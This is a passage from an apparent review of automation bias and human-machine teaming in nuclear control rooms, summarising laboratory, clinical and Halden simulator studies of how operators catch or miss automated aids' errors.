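Tasks can also move back from the machine to the operator. In adaptive automation, the system decides when to shift work between them, perhaps at set times, when the operator's performance drops, or when something critical happens. In adaptable automation, the operator decides. A reactor crew might control a tank's level by hand on a quiet night and let the machine take over routine jobs when alarms increase. That would address both Bainbridge's worry about idle operators and the later finding that busy operators stop checking. In the model, freeing a busy operator's attention should improve noticing, and regular manual work should improve the response.

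Each handover also creates a chance to lose track of who is doing what. An operator may be too busy to hand over a task, and a machine that takes one without warning may cause confusion. The U.S. Air Force guidelines usually let the airman decide, except when the person cannot act, there is too little time, or something like a collision is imminent. They also call for automating only where necessary and at the lowest level necessary, so this early case for teaming was not a general argument for more automation.

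Crews can also practice with machines that trainers have set to fail. The National Academies committee wanted teams to train with both accurate and inaccurate AI, and suggested perturbation training, in which trainers disrupt a task so that the team has to adapt. This should help crews notice failures and respond to them. In aviation, according to Stein, training that exposes people to failures helps more than warnings do, though it does not eliminate automation bias. If the machine failed in every simulator session, operators might come to expect errors and reject more good advice, so trainers would also need sessions in which the machine was right and the crew's first guess was wrong.

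Bye suggests, as a "wild idea," bringing this kind of practice into the job. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, sometimes invent false information. Designers might exploit that weakness by giving operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them alert. Bye concedes that this may be too wild, and the difficulty is clear from the error model. Suppose a machine is wrong 2 percent of the time and operators catch 30 percent of its errors, so that 14 errors per 1,000 cases get through. If the system replaced 5 percent of its advice with deliberate errors, about 69 pieces of advice per 1,000 would be wrong. Operators would have to catch about 80 percent of them just to keep the number getting through at 14.

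Planting errors in the software's advice would be safer if the software revealed each one before anyone acted on it. Real errors would then be no more common than before, and any gain in alertness would be a benefit. But operators who knew that some advice was false might lose time doubting it in an emergency. If the software stopped planting errors during emergencies, operators might learn to check its advice only during normal operation.

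Personal accountability is meant to motivate people to check. In Huang and colleagues' model of delegation, people may check too little because they do not bear the full consequences of an error. Naming one person who must answer for each check should raise c and stop colleagues from assuming that someone else has looked. Stein wants organizations to assign responsibility this way when nuclear safety reviewers use AI. The effect would depend on what people had to answer for. Operators who expected blame only for following bad advice would have a reason to reject good advice too, while those who expected blame only for overruling the machine would have a reason to accept everything. Supervisors would therefore need to examine both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected advice.

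### Redesigning a diagnosis aid

Bye asks whether an AI system in a control room should present a final diagnosis or help operators explore possible causes. The choice could matter a great deal, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose a reactor has shut down automatically, but the pressure in its cooling circuit keeps falling. A diagnostic aid reads the alarms and instruments and reports that a pipe is leaking inside the containment building. In fact, a tube has cracked in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils separate water to drive the turbine. The crew needs to know this to isolate the damaged generator before more radioactive water escapes into the turbine side of the plant. A radiation monitor would help tell the two faults apart, but it has stopped sending data. In the original design, the aid displays its diagnosis within seconds and does not mention the missing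 monitor.

The redesign combines three remedies. First, the shift supervisor enters a diagnosis before the aid displays its own. If the supervisor has not entered one within three minutes, the aid displays its answer anyway, so that a struggling crew still gets help. In this scenario, the supervisor has noticed the water level in one steam generator rising for no obvious reason and suspects a cracked tube.

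Second, the aid lists its leading diagnoses with a confidence rating for each, the readings that support them and any readings it lacks. The crew sees that the aid rates a pipe leak only somewhat more likely than a cracked tube, and that it has no reading from the radiation monitor. The supervisor sends a worker with a handheld instrument to check the steam line.

Third, the crew has practiced in a simulator with an aid that was sometimes wrong, even when it displayed high confidence. The crew therefore knows how to isolate a steam generator without the aid.

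This example uses invented figures to illustrate how the remedies would combine. Suppose the aid misdiagnoses 2 percent of faults. Under the original design, crews notice half of its errors and respond correctly to 60 percent of those, so c is 0.30. They also reject 1 percent of its correct diagnoses. About 24 faults in 1,000 end badly. Under the redesign, crews notice 80 percent of errors and respond correctly to 75 percent of those, so c rises to 0.60. If they still reject only 1 percent of correct diagnoses, the total falls to about 18.

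However, crews that form their own view first may hold on to it. If they rejected 2 percent of correct diagnoses, about 28 cases in 1,000 would end in error, more than before. The redesign reduces total errors only if crews reject less than about 1.6 percent of correct diagnoses. It could still be worthwhile above that level if following a wrong diagnosis did more harm than rejecting a right one, but the plant would have to measure both rates to find out.

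The first two changes help only when the aid has something to display. If it failed to react to a slow leak during normal operation, nothing would prompt the supervisor to enter a diagnosis.

### Why teaming is "no panacea"

Horowitz and colleagues considered human-machine teaming as a way to manage the risks of automation in nuclear forces and called it "no panacea." One reason is that automation bias can affect even people who keep the final decision. Another, similar to Bainbridge's argument, is that operators who correctly decide to intervene may be unable to do so effectively because their skills have faded or they do not understand the automation well enough.

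Their other reasons concern the organizations that would have to make teaming work. Reliable teaming requires good design, testing, training, leadership and culture, and Horowitz and colleagues cite research suggesting that bureaucratic factors matter at least as much as technical ones. Militaries would also have to spend more time and money and accept some loss of operational effectiveness. Commanders expect nuclear forces always to be ready to launch and never to launch by accident or without authority, and the political scientist Scott Sagan judged it effectively impossible to guarantee both. A warning crew that spent two minutes forming an independent judgment would use most of the three minutes it has.

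Horowitz and colleagues also point out that the consequences of nuclear war make it hard to say how safe is safe enough. They still think automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis if militaries used it properly.

The remedies partly address the first two reasons. Recording a diagnosis first is meant to stop people from deferring to the machine, and practice with failures is meant to preserve their ability to take over. Better displays cannot make a military pay for years of training or give a president more time. Reactor operators have some advantages here, because many faults leave time for a second look and an unsure crew can often shut the reactor down safely.

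Advocates of teaming acknowledged that it still needed research. The National Academies committee described 57 research objectives as prerequisites for safely introducing AI into critical operations. It expected the longest-term ones to take 10 to 15 years, which would mean finishing them between 2031 and 2036.

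## Laboratory experiments with pilots, students and clinicians

Researchers outside the nuclear industry have tested automation bias and several of these remedies. In most of the experiments, people work with an automated aid programmed to fail at chosen moments, and the experimenter counts the failures they catch. If participants are randomly assigned to different versions of the aid, or to no aid, a large difference between the groups can be attributed to the aid rather than to differences between the people.

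### Steady machines and complacency

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they described as the first evidence that complacency harms performance. They had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored other equipment for faults, and they had to step in when it missed one.

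*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version of the experiment with 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. For half the participants, the automation's reliability was constant, with some given a system that always caught 14 of the 16 faults and others one that always caught 9. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9. Average reliability was the same for both halves, and the experimenters told everyone that the automation would miss some faults.

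In the first ten minutes, people with the alternating system and people with the steady system did not differ significantly. After that, people with the alternating system caught far more of the faults the system missed, and they were catching over 80 percent after the fourth ten-minute block. The detection rate of people with the steady system stayed low. In the 1993 experiments, the gap opened after about 20 minutes.

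A person who weighed the effort of checking against the chance of an error, as in Lijo's model, would watch the system that missed seven faults much more closely than the one that missed two. The experiment found no significant difference between the two systems, although with about six people on each, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Whether a system's behavior changed did make a difference. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that routine and repetition lead people to form an early view of a machine and stop revising it. This is a concern for nuclear operators, whose machines are designed to be as steady as possible.

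The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with the steady system then improved but did not catch up with the others.

When people had nothing to do except monitor, complacency disappeared and they caught failures very efficiently, whether the system was steady or not. This supports the view that complacency comes from competition for attention, and seems to contradict Bainbridge's worry about the quiet night shift. However, each session lasted 30 minutes, about Bainbridge's limit for effective monitoring, and a reactor operator's shift lasts many times longer.

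### Missing advice and wrong advice

The students in Skitka's flying experiment missed about 41 percent of the events that their aid failed to flag. The aid also told them six times to do something that the gauges or the map contradicted. On average, they obeyed 3.92 of these six prompts, or 65 percent, and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment in 1999, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported the figures to pilots.

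The table breaks the 100 events down by what the aid did.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct advice | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no advice or wrong advice | 12 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students gained about 11 correct responses on events where the aid was right and lost about 6 on events where it failed. If each mistake had done twice as much harm when the aid failed as when it was right, they would have been better off without it. All mistakes counted the same in the flying game, but in a nuclear plant the faults that automation misses may be the unusual ones that matter most.

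In terms of the earlier error model, students caught 35 percent of the aid's errors when it gave wrong advice, a smaller share than when it was silent. A false missile alert is wrong advice, so the 35 percent figure is more relevant to warning crews.

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. According to Aviation Today, pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would help confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the warning system falsely reported an engine fire, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterward, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

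The pilots may not have realized that they had broken their own rule. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots who described their decisions were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. A crew's account of a false alarm may therefore make its checking look more thorough than it was and mislead investigators who rely on interviews.

Shutting down a simulated engine has no real consequences, so pilots might be slower to do it in a real aircraft. But another simulator study suggests that the aid itself affected their decisions. Aviation Today reports that 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically.

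### Not looking, or looking and not believing

People could follow wrong advice because they never look at the gauges, or because they look but trust the machine more. Displaying the gauge next to the advice would help in the first case but do little in the second.

Skitka gave students written scenarios that stated what the computer recommended, what the gauges showed and how reliable each was. In one, 61 students imagined that they were the shift supervisor at a nuclear plant. For half of them, the computer reported that the core was overheating and recommended an emergency shutdown, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed overheating and the computer reported no problem. The scenarios also varied whether each source was 80 or 90 percent reliable, and whether a mistaken decision not to shut down would endanger people nearby.

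On average, the students favored neither source. Scenarios about an aircraft and a car gave the same result. They did favor whichever source called for action, so they chose shutdown about two-thirds of the time in both versions of the nuclear scenario. The preference was stronger when staying online might release radioactivity. This preference would push a reactor crew toward an unnecessary shutdown, which is usually the safer mistake. A warning officer might feel that a crisis demands reporting an attack, and a false report could be the worse mistake.

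Skitka concluded that people who followed wrong advice in the flying task had mostly not checked it, and found this encouraging because good displays or training can direct people's attention. In the nuclear scenario, the students varied widely around the average, spread evenly from those who always sided with the computer to those who always sided with the gauges. These 61 students read a paragraph under no pressure and with no other task, and the scenario gave the exact reliability of each source, which no real operator knows.

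### More automation

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* to see how the effects of automation change with its degree. As machines did more, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed.

A plant therefore can't choose how much to automate by looking only at ordinary days. Suppose it replaces an aid that highlights readings with one that diagnoses faults, and the crew makes fewer mistakes every month for years. Those years show the benefit but not the harm, which appears only when the new aid is wrong. But Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that laboratory results like these predict performance in workplaces as complex as control rooms.

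One way to limit the drawbacks of automation is to move a task back and forth between the person and the machine. Parasuraman and colleagues tested a simple form of this in the 1992 report. People did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, worked for ten minutes with one of them automated, then did all three by hand for another ten, and repeated this cycle four times. Automating one task improved their steering and monitoring, though the benefit shrank with practice. They showed no lasting loss of skill when they took the task back.

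The study also measured how well people supervised the automated task. The experimenters programmed small deviations into it, such as a slow drift off target, and people reported noticing only 50 percent of them for steering, 40 percent for monitoring and 25 percent for fuel management. People could return to manual work without difficulty after ten minutes of automation, but they had paid only partial attention during it. The researchers did not know whether the same would hold after longer periods, such as when a reactor operator takes over a task after months.

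### A second person

Two people watching independently should miss far fewer machine errors than one. Skitka tested this with 144 students in 48 one-person and 48 two-person crews. In the two-person crews, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the displays and worked through multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across all the crews, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to flag and obeyed 3.25 of its six wrong prompts. A companion study of pilots, all in two-person crews, also found that the bias persisted.

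When several people share a task, each tends to try less hard. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people who worked alone. Aviation Today reports a suggestion from this research that people may slack off in the same way when the other member of the group is a computer. In the flying experiment, students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. They filled in the questionnaire afterward, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves. Still, the result gives some support to Shneiderman's objection that designers should not encourage people to think of a machine as a teammate.

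The students were strangers who had practiced together for about ten minutes at most, whereas a licensed crew trains together for years and has fixed roles and habits for challenging each other. The second student also had arithmetic to do and was only partly free to watch, though a real shift supervisor has other duties too. The result does show that adding a person is not enough. A second person helps only if someone has arranged for the two to look separately.

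### Warnings and accountability

The same experiment tested three kinds of instruction. Some students were told they could check the aid's prompts against the gauges, and others were told they had to. The remaining students also learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half the students in each group saw the word "Verify" next to every prompt.

Students who learned about the bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 for students told only that they could check and 3.31 for those told that they must. Telling students they must check did not significantly reduce errors. Neither did the on-screen reminder, which appeared with every prompt, right or wrong, and so gave no information about which ones to doubt.

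None of the instructions reduced errors of omission. That makes sense, because a wary person can check a wrong prompt but gets no sign that anything needs checking when a prompt is missing. To catch those failures, people would have to watch the gauges constantly, which is the work the aid was supposed to save them.

Skitka gives no figure for how often the trained students rejected correct prompts. The drop from 3.84 to 2.59 would be much less meaningful if training had simply made them more suspicious of all prompts.

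In research that Stein cites, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors. When Mosier and colleagues tried to impose accountability on professional pilots, it had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

That comparison can't show that feeling accountable made pilots check more. The researchers made it only after the main test had failed, and conscientious pilots might both feel more responsible and check more. If so, naming a responsible person for each check, as Stein recommends, would do less than choosing the right person for the job. Professional pilots may also feel accountable already, since they are usually on board. Reactor operators may too, since they hold personal licenses, and then another rule about responsibility would add little.

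### Practice with failures

The best evidence for training with machines that fail comes from an experiment with engineering students in Berlin. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. It somewhat resembles a control room because five automatic subsystems keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits, and the operator steps in when a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. An aid sounded an alarm for each fault, named its cause and listed the steps to fix it. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, flow rates and other readings, each of which disappeared after ten seconds.

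Twenty-four students took part, and the analysis covered 23. They first spent a four-hour session learning to find and fix faults by hand. On another day they trained with the aid. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail, when it missed two of the ten faults in training. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the 10th and 13th, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

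| Aid's failure | Students who were only warned | Students who had seen missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked the fault |
| Second missed alarm | 22% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked the fault |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% followed it | About 74% followed it |

Most students who received only a warning were unprepared, while those who experienced two failures in training did much better. Students who had seen the failures also checked readings more often when no alarm was sounding, about 19 times a minute compared with 14. The second row shows that the other students learned the same lesson from the first real failure. In a nuclear plant, that first failure might be the accident, so it is much better for a crew to experience it in a simulator.

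Students who had learned in training to distrust the aid's silence still trusted its diagnoses, even wrong ones. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor more closely when the aid was silent. People therefore seem to judge each function of a machine separately. This means that a failure in one function doesn't make them reject the others, but also that trainers have to anticipate each kind of failure, which is the limit of simulators that Bainbridge pointed out.

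The experiment also gives only partial support to Skitka's conclusion that people go wrong because they don't look. Before the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, the students who later rejected it checked about 89 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 percent for those who later followed it. But about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. They either did not understand what they saw or did not believe it, and a better display of the same readings would probably not have helped them.

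The groups were small, and they took the test immediately after training. Nuclear crews would have to remember the lesson for months between simulator sessions, while their experience with a machine that almost never fails taught them the opposite.

### Clinicians with AI

Older aids followed fixed rules, and the students in these experiments could see on a gauge whether an aid was right. AI systems that predict how a patient will do are harder to check, because the evidence is often ambiguous. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses who monitored patients remotely. Each judged ten cases from vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. Depending on the condition, they had no AI help, a predicted percentage chance that the patient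 would soon need emergency care, AI notes that picked out relevant data, or both.

More accurate predictions improved people's performance by 50 to 60 percent. When the predictions were most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 percent.

These percentages describe changes in how well people rated emergency patients high and the others low, not shares of correct answers. The university's summary doesn't give the formula, but a fall of more than 100 percent makes sense only for a score that can drop below zero, such as the gap between the average ratings of the two kinds of patient. If people without AI rated emergencies 3 points higher on average than other patients, a 50 percent improvement would widen the gap to 4.5 points, and a 100 percent fall would close it, so that people could no longer tell the two apart. A larger fall would mean that they worried more about the patients who were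 fine, so on this reading the worst predictions reversed people's own judgment.

The notes were meant to guard against this by pointing to data that did not support a wrong prediction, but they had very little effect. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, thought the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else. Because the experiment varied the prediction and the notes separately, it can show that the prediction was responsible, which a study of hospital records could not. Only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed nurses, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about experienced staff.

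Stein's review covers clinicians who were further along in their careers. In a randomized study across 13 US states, an accurate AI model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points, or about 11 more wrong diagnoses in every 100. Because these figures are percentage points of accuracy, they can't be compared with Ohio State's percentages. In another study, trainee doctors' accuracy in reading heart tracings fell from 57 to 48 percent when they used a deliberately inaccurate system.

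Stein also reports a figure relevant to having operators record their own diagnosis first. In several studies of clinical decision aids, clinicians gave an answer, saw the aid's advice and then answered again. Between 6 and 11 percent of the time, they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Recording a first answer does not stop people from abandoning it, but it lets supervisors see when they do, which would be useful in a control room even if it did not prevent errors.

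### Explanations

Explanations, which many designers hope will make people follow AI less blindly, did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased model in the study across 13 states. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw the model's explanations and by 11.3 points among those who saw none. Given this result and the Ohio State notes, explanations are one of the weaker remedies for wrong advice in medicine.

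Tong, who is much more hopeful, would reply that these explanations were too narrow. Tong thinks a good explanation should help people understand the machine's goal, what it is bad at and when they should step in. A machine might display a note that it flagged a reading as an outlier but tends to overreact to noise in that kind of data. This is closer to what experienced operators know about their instruments, and it would warn them about a type of error rather than support a particular answer. This is still a proposal, and the warnings could only cover weaknesses that the machine's designers know about.

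The time and effort needed for checking are probably the larger obstacle. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that explanations help only under certain conditions, especially when following them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a real reason to scrutinize the result. In Lijo's model, a good explanation has to shorten the time needed to find an error. A note that reads "radiation monitor not responding" does this for a reactor crew because it sends someone to take the missing reading, whereas a page of reasons why a pipe leak is likely does not. A warning crew with three minutes would have time for the note at most.

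Rayo and colleagues conclude instead that developers should test people and AI together, on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. They also want a machine to show people where its assessment does not match the actual situation, even when it cannot detect the mismatch. For a prediction, that would mean showing the raw data prominently enough to compete with the red bar for attention.

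### Rare failures and long habits

In all these experiments the machine failed far more often than a nuclear system does. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in 67 minutes, or once every five or six minutes. The steady system in the 1992 experiment missed a fault every five minutes at best. In the Berlin simulation, students worked for about an hour before the aid failed.

This could distort the results in either direction. Frequent failures might teach volunteers to be careful, in which case nuclear operators would do worse than the students. The Berlin students became much more alert after a single missed alarm. But people learn from a failure only if they find out about it. In Skitka's task, a gauge that a student had overlooked returned to normal after ten seconds, and the student flew on without knowing. Real operators often find out, sometimes through a formal investigation, and then train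 on what went wrong.

The participants also differ from reactor operators. An operator who misses a gauge could lose a license or a plant, while a student in an experiment loses nothing. Operators know their instruments well enough to notice when a reading makes no physical sense. Stein reports that experts are generally less vulnerable to automation bias than novices, although the pilots who shut down a healthy engine were experts.

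Experimenters can't easily close the gap by making failures rarer, because each person can be surprised by a first failure only once. If a machine failed on one shift in a thousand, researchers would have to watch about 50,000 shifts to see 50 such surprises. A simulator lets them plant the failure, but a crew in a simulator already expects something to go wrong.

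## Simulator experiments with reactor operators

Experiments with students playing a flying game give only weak evidence of what a licensed reactor crew would do. Evidence on the crews themselves comes from simulators, much of it from one laboratory in Halden, Norway.

### The Halden laboratory

A full-scope simulator reproduces a whole control room and connects it to a computer model of the plant. If an operator closes a valve, the pressures, temperatures and alarms respond much as they would in a real reactor, and researchers can make any component fail. Halden's simulator laboratory, HAMMLAB, belongs to Norway's Institute for Energy Technology. Twenty organizations from twelve countries, including the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, take part in the research. The research budget for 2024 to 2026 is 14.58 million euros, according to *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project*,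 a web page of the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency.

HAMMLAB's main advantage is that its volunteers are licensed operators who run real plants, but few of them are available. One crew took part in studies there in 2022 and seven in 2023. Recruiting 30 crews for an experiment would take more than four years at the 2023 rate. Researchers can get more from a small sample by having each crew work under every condition and comparing it with itself, but a sample of eight crews is still small.

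Halden's researchers have studied automation since at least 1997. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*, lists seven experiments from 1997 to 2004 on subjects such as trust, automated procedures and teamwork. Jamieson and Skraaning had become disillusioned with the idea that designers can predict how people will perform from how much of the work a machine does.

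### Showing crews what the automation is doing

Transparency, one of the teaming remedies, has been tested with licensed crews. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) describes three experiments in a full-scope simulator.

In the first two experiments, the displays showed the automation that acts on individual parts of the plant, such as controllers that hold a quantity steady, interlocks that block an unsafe action and programs that limit or protect equipment. An interlock might stop a pump from starting because a valve is shut. If the display doesn't show this, the crew has to work out why the pump won't start during a fault. A transparent display could mark the pump as blocked and name the valve. In both experiments, transparency appeared to improve the operators' performance.

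In the third experiment, the automation took over the steps of a procedure, and dedicated displays showed what it was doing. This time the benefit did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise designers not to assume that transparency will help with "agent-oriented" automation, which carries out tasks much as a human operator would.

Attention may explain the difference. An operator dealing with a blocked pump is already looking at the pump, so a note beside it takes almost no effort to read, while a separate display about an automated agent is one more thing to watch. But the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and how it was displayed, so its results can't be used to tell which change mattered.

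This is awkward for advocates of teaming because the machines they have in mind, which propose steps, carry them out and report back, resemble the automation in the third experiment more than the controllers and interlocks in the first two. The evidence from crews is strongest for making ordinary automation visible, which a designer could do without thinking of the machine as a teammate. Better performance is also a broader result than catching more of the machine's errors, which is what c represents in the earlier error model.

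"Transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) explain that human-factors specialists use the word for automation whose goals, activities and effects operators can see. Engineers who design networks or remote-controlled machines use it for technology that works so smoothly that the user does not notice it. Skraaning and colleagues call the first "seeing-into" transparency and the second "seeing-through." Bye's explanation of "seeing-through," given earlier, also includes showing what the automation is doing for the user. A plant that ordered "transparent" automation without defining the term could receive a system that runs invisibly in the background.

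Evidence from outside nuclear power does not make up for the failed third experiment. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of the leading design model for transparent machine agents, which came from US military research on command and control. More transparency improved performance in some tests, as the model predicted, but not in others. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and one of the newer experiments found no effect on people's awareness of the situation. Designers had also put different information on displays that supposedly followed the model, so a good result with one display is weak evidence that another will work. Skraaning and colleagues thought it too early to treat the model as validated.

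### Does more automation make failures worse?

Onnasch and colleagues found that as automation increases, people perform better in routine conditions but worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator and did not find it. The operators used a computerized procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system, by hand and with three degrees of computer support. During the tests, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the failure about as well as crews with less, and they scored better on a measure of situation awareness, for which operators judged how important various plant readings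 were at that moment. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most serious is that the simulated failure was in a valve, while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as leaving out a step or displaying an open valve as closed. If the aid works and the fault lies elsewhere, more automated help might well make the fault easier to handle, so it would be no surprise to find that automation did no harm.

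They also objected that the study didn't measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, and this partly reflects general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues added that eight crews might be too few to detect a difference, and that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' own ratings. Those ratings followed the lumberjack pattern, as operators reported more "out-of-the-loop" problems when automation increased.

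A rough calculation supports the worry about sample size. Suppose more automation does make failures harder to handle, so that three in four crews would do worse with it. With eight crews, a simple count of how many did worse would be statistically significant only if all eight did, which would happen about one time in ten. Measuring how much worse each crew did would be more sensitive, but results from eight crews would still be weak evidence that there is no effect.

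In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning corrected what they regarded as a misrepresentation, answered each objection and kept their skeptical conclusion.

Their data support only the narrower claim that licensed crews with more automation coped about as well as crews with less when equipment failed but the procedure system worked. This is useful because equipment failures are a large part of what crews train for. But the data don't show how the same crews would have done if the procedure system had sent them to the wrong step.

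The laboratory experiments cited by the other side did make the automation fail, but Wickens and colleagues conceded that their analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. They thought it plausible that the effect might be weaker or even absent there, and called the question open. Neither body of evidence available to a plant deciding how much to automate therefore combines real operators with the relevant failures.

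### What counts as an automation failure

The dispute over the broken valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to argue, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), that researchers had been thinking about failure too narrowly. Skraaning presented their classification of failures again in a talk, *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (2024).

In an elementary failure, a programming error, hardware malfunction or power loss makes the automation's output wrong or missing. The aids in Skitka's flying game and the Berlin life-support simulation failed in this way.

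Other failures are systemic and can occur even when every part works as its designers intended. A faulty sensor may feed bad data to a working controller, two automatic systems may work against each other, or automation may hide a broken component by compensating for it, like the controller in Bainbridge's argument that keeps a leaking tank full. Skraaning's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose automation worked as designed but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input.

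The classification also covers human mistakes, such as setting up the automation incorrectly, and breakdowns between people and automation, such as when a system blocks an action the operator needs to take.

Laboratory experiments mostly test elementary failures because these are easy to stage, for example by deleting an alarm and counting who notices. Systemic failures may be the larger risk in a nuclear plant, which has many layers of automation. They would also be harder to catch, because the gauge operators usually check may look normal. A crew that missed such a failure would have shown automation bias only if another instrument had shown the problem.

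Halden has built a small laboratory where Skraaning's team wants to learn how these failures affect safety and what might help. Operators work one at a time on a simulator of a small modular reactor, a compact and highly automated design. They face scenarios in which the automation keeps working toward its set goals without detecting that part of the plant has broken. Testing people individually makes recruitment easier, but it means there is no colleague present who might notice the problem.

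The draft program for a Halden meeting in October 2026, IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2026*, lists simulator studies on what happens when operators lose the overview display they rely on and on how they check one another's work when running several small reactors at once. It also lists an experiment on whether people can tell a cyberattack from an ordinary fault. The program gives titles but no findings. The lost-display study is the most relevant to automation bias, since it would show whether operators had kept their own picture of the plant or depended on the display for it.

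### When the instruments are false

In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019) of Sandia National Laboratories had two operators deal with serious leaks in a simulator at Idaho National Laboratory. In some runs, the indicators falsely showed that all was normal, as they might in a cyberattack. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, also made control-room displays imitate normal operation.

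The crew faced two kinds of leak. In one, a pair of valves opened and let high-pressure coolant into piping too weak to hold it. In the other, a pressure relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island. They went through each leak once with accurate indicators and twice with false ones, and unrelated faults in between kept them from guessing what was coming. Nobody told them about the false indicators until the end.

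The reactor core had enough cooling in every run, and neither the operators' workload nor their ratings of their own performance differed significantly between true and false indicators. The two operators noticed that something was wrong in a few of the runs. They joked after one run that it could be a cyberattack, and another run reminded them of Three Mile Island.

This result is only slightly encouraging. The experiment was a pilot with a single crew, smaller than a normal shift. The truthful runs came first, while the operators were still searching for the right panels, so those runs felt harder than they should have. According to the simulator's logs, the plant's automatic safety systems also acted during the scenarios. A safe outcome may have owed as much to those systems as to the operators, and the experiment could not separate their effects.

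The operators' account of their work is more informative than the scores. They said their job is to follow the procedures until the plant is stable, and that diagnosis comes afterward. They had spent the first day trying to work out what was happening, then decided this was unrealistic and followed the steps. A crew that works this way is less exposed to a wrong diagnosis from a machine, because it does not act on a diagnosis, but more exposed to a wrong reading at a step where the procedure tells it what to do next.

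### How many errors colleagues catch

Teaming depends on people checking the machine and each other. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024), a report for the US regulator, compiles data on how often operators correct mistakes. The largest set comes from licensed Korean crews training on full-scope simulators of their own plants. Researchers counted the crews' errors and how many were corrected, either by the person who made the error or by a colleague. Some crews worked in older analog control rooms and others in digital ones, with large shared displays, personal workstations and computerized procedures.

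| Kind of task | Analog: errors left uncorrected | Digital: errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering and reporting information | 11 of 17 (65%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Interpreting the situation | 6 of 8 (75%) | 1 of 1 |
| Planning and giving instructions | 60 of 83 (72%) | 106 of 146 (73%) |
| Carrying out actions | 11 of 20 (55%) | 67 of 77 (87%) |

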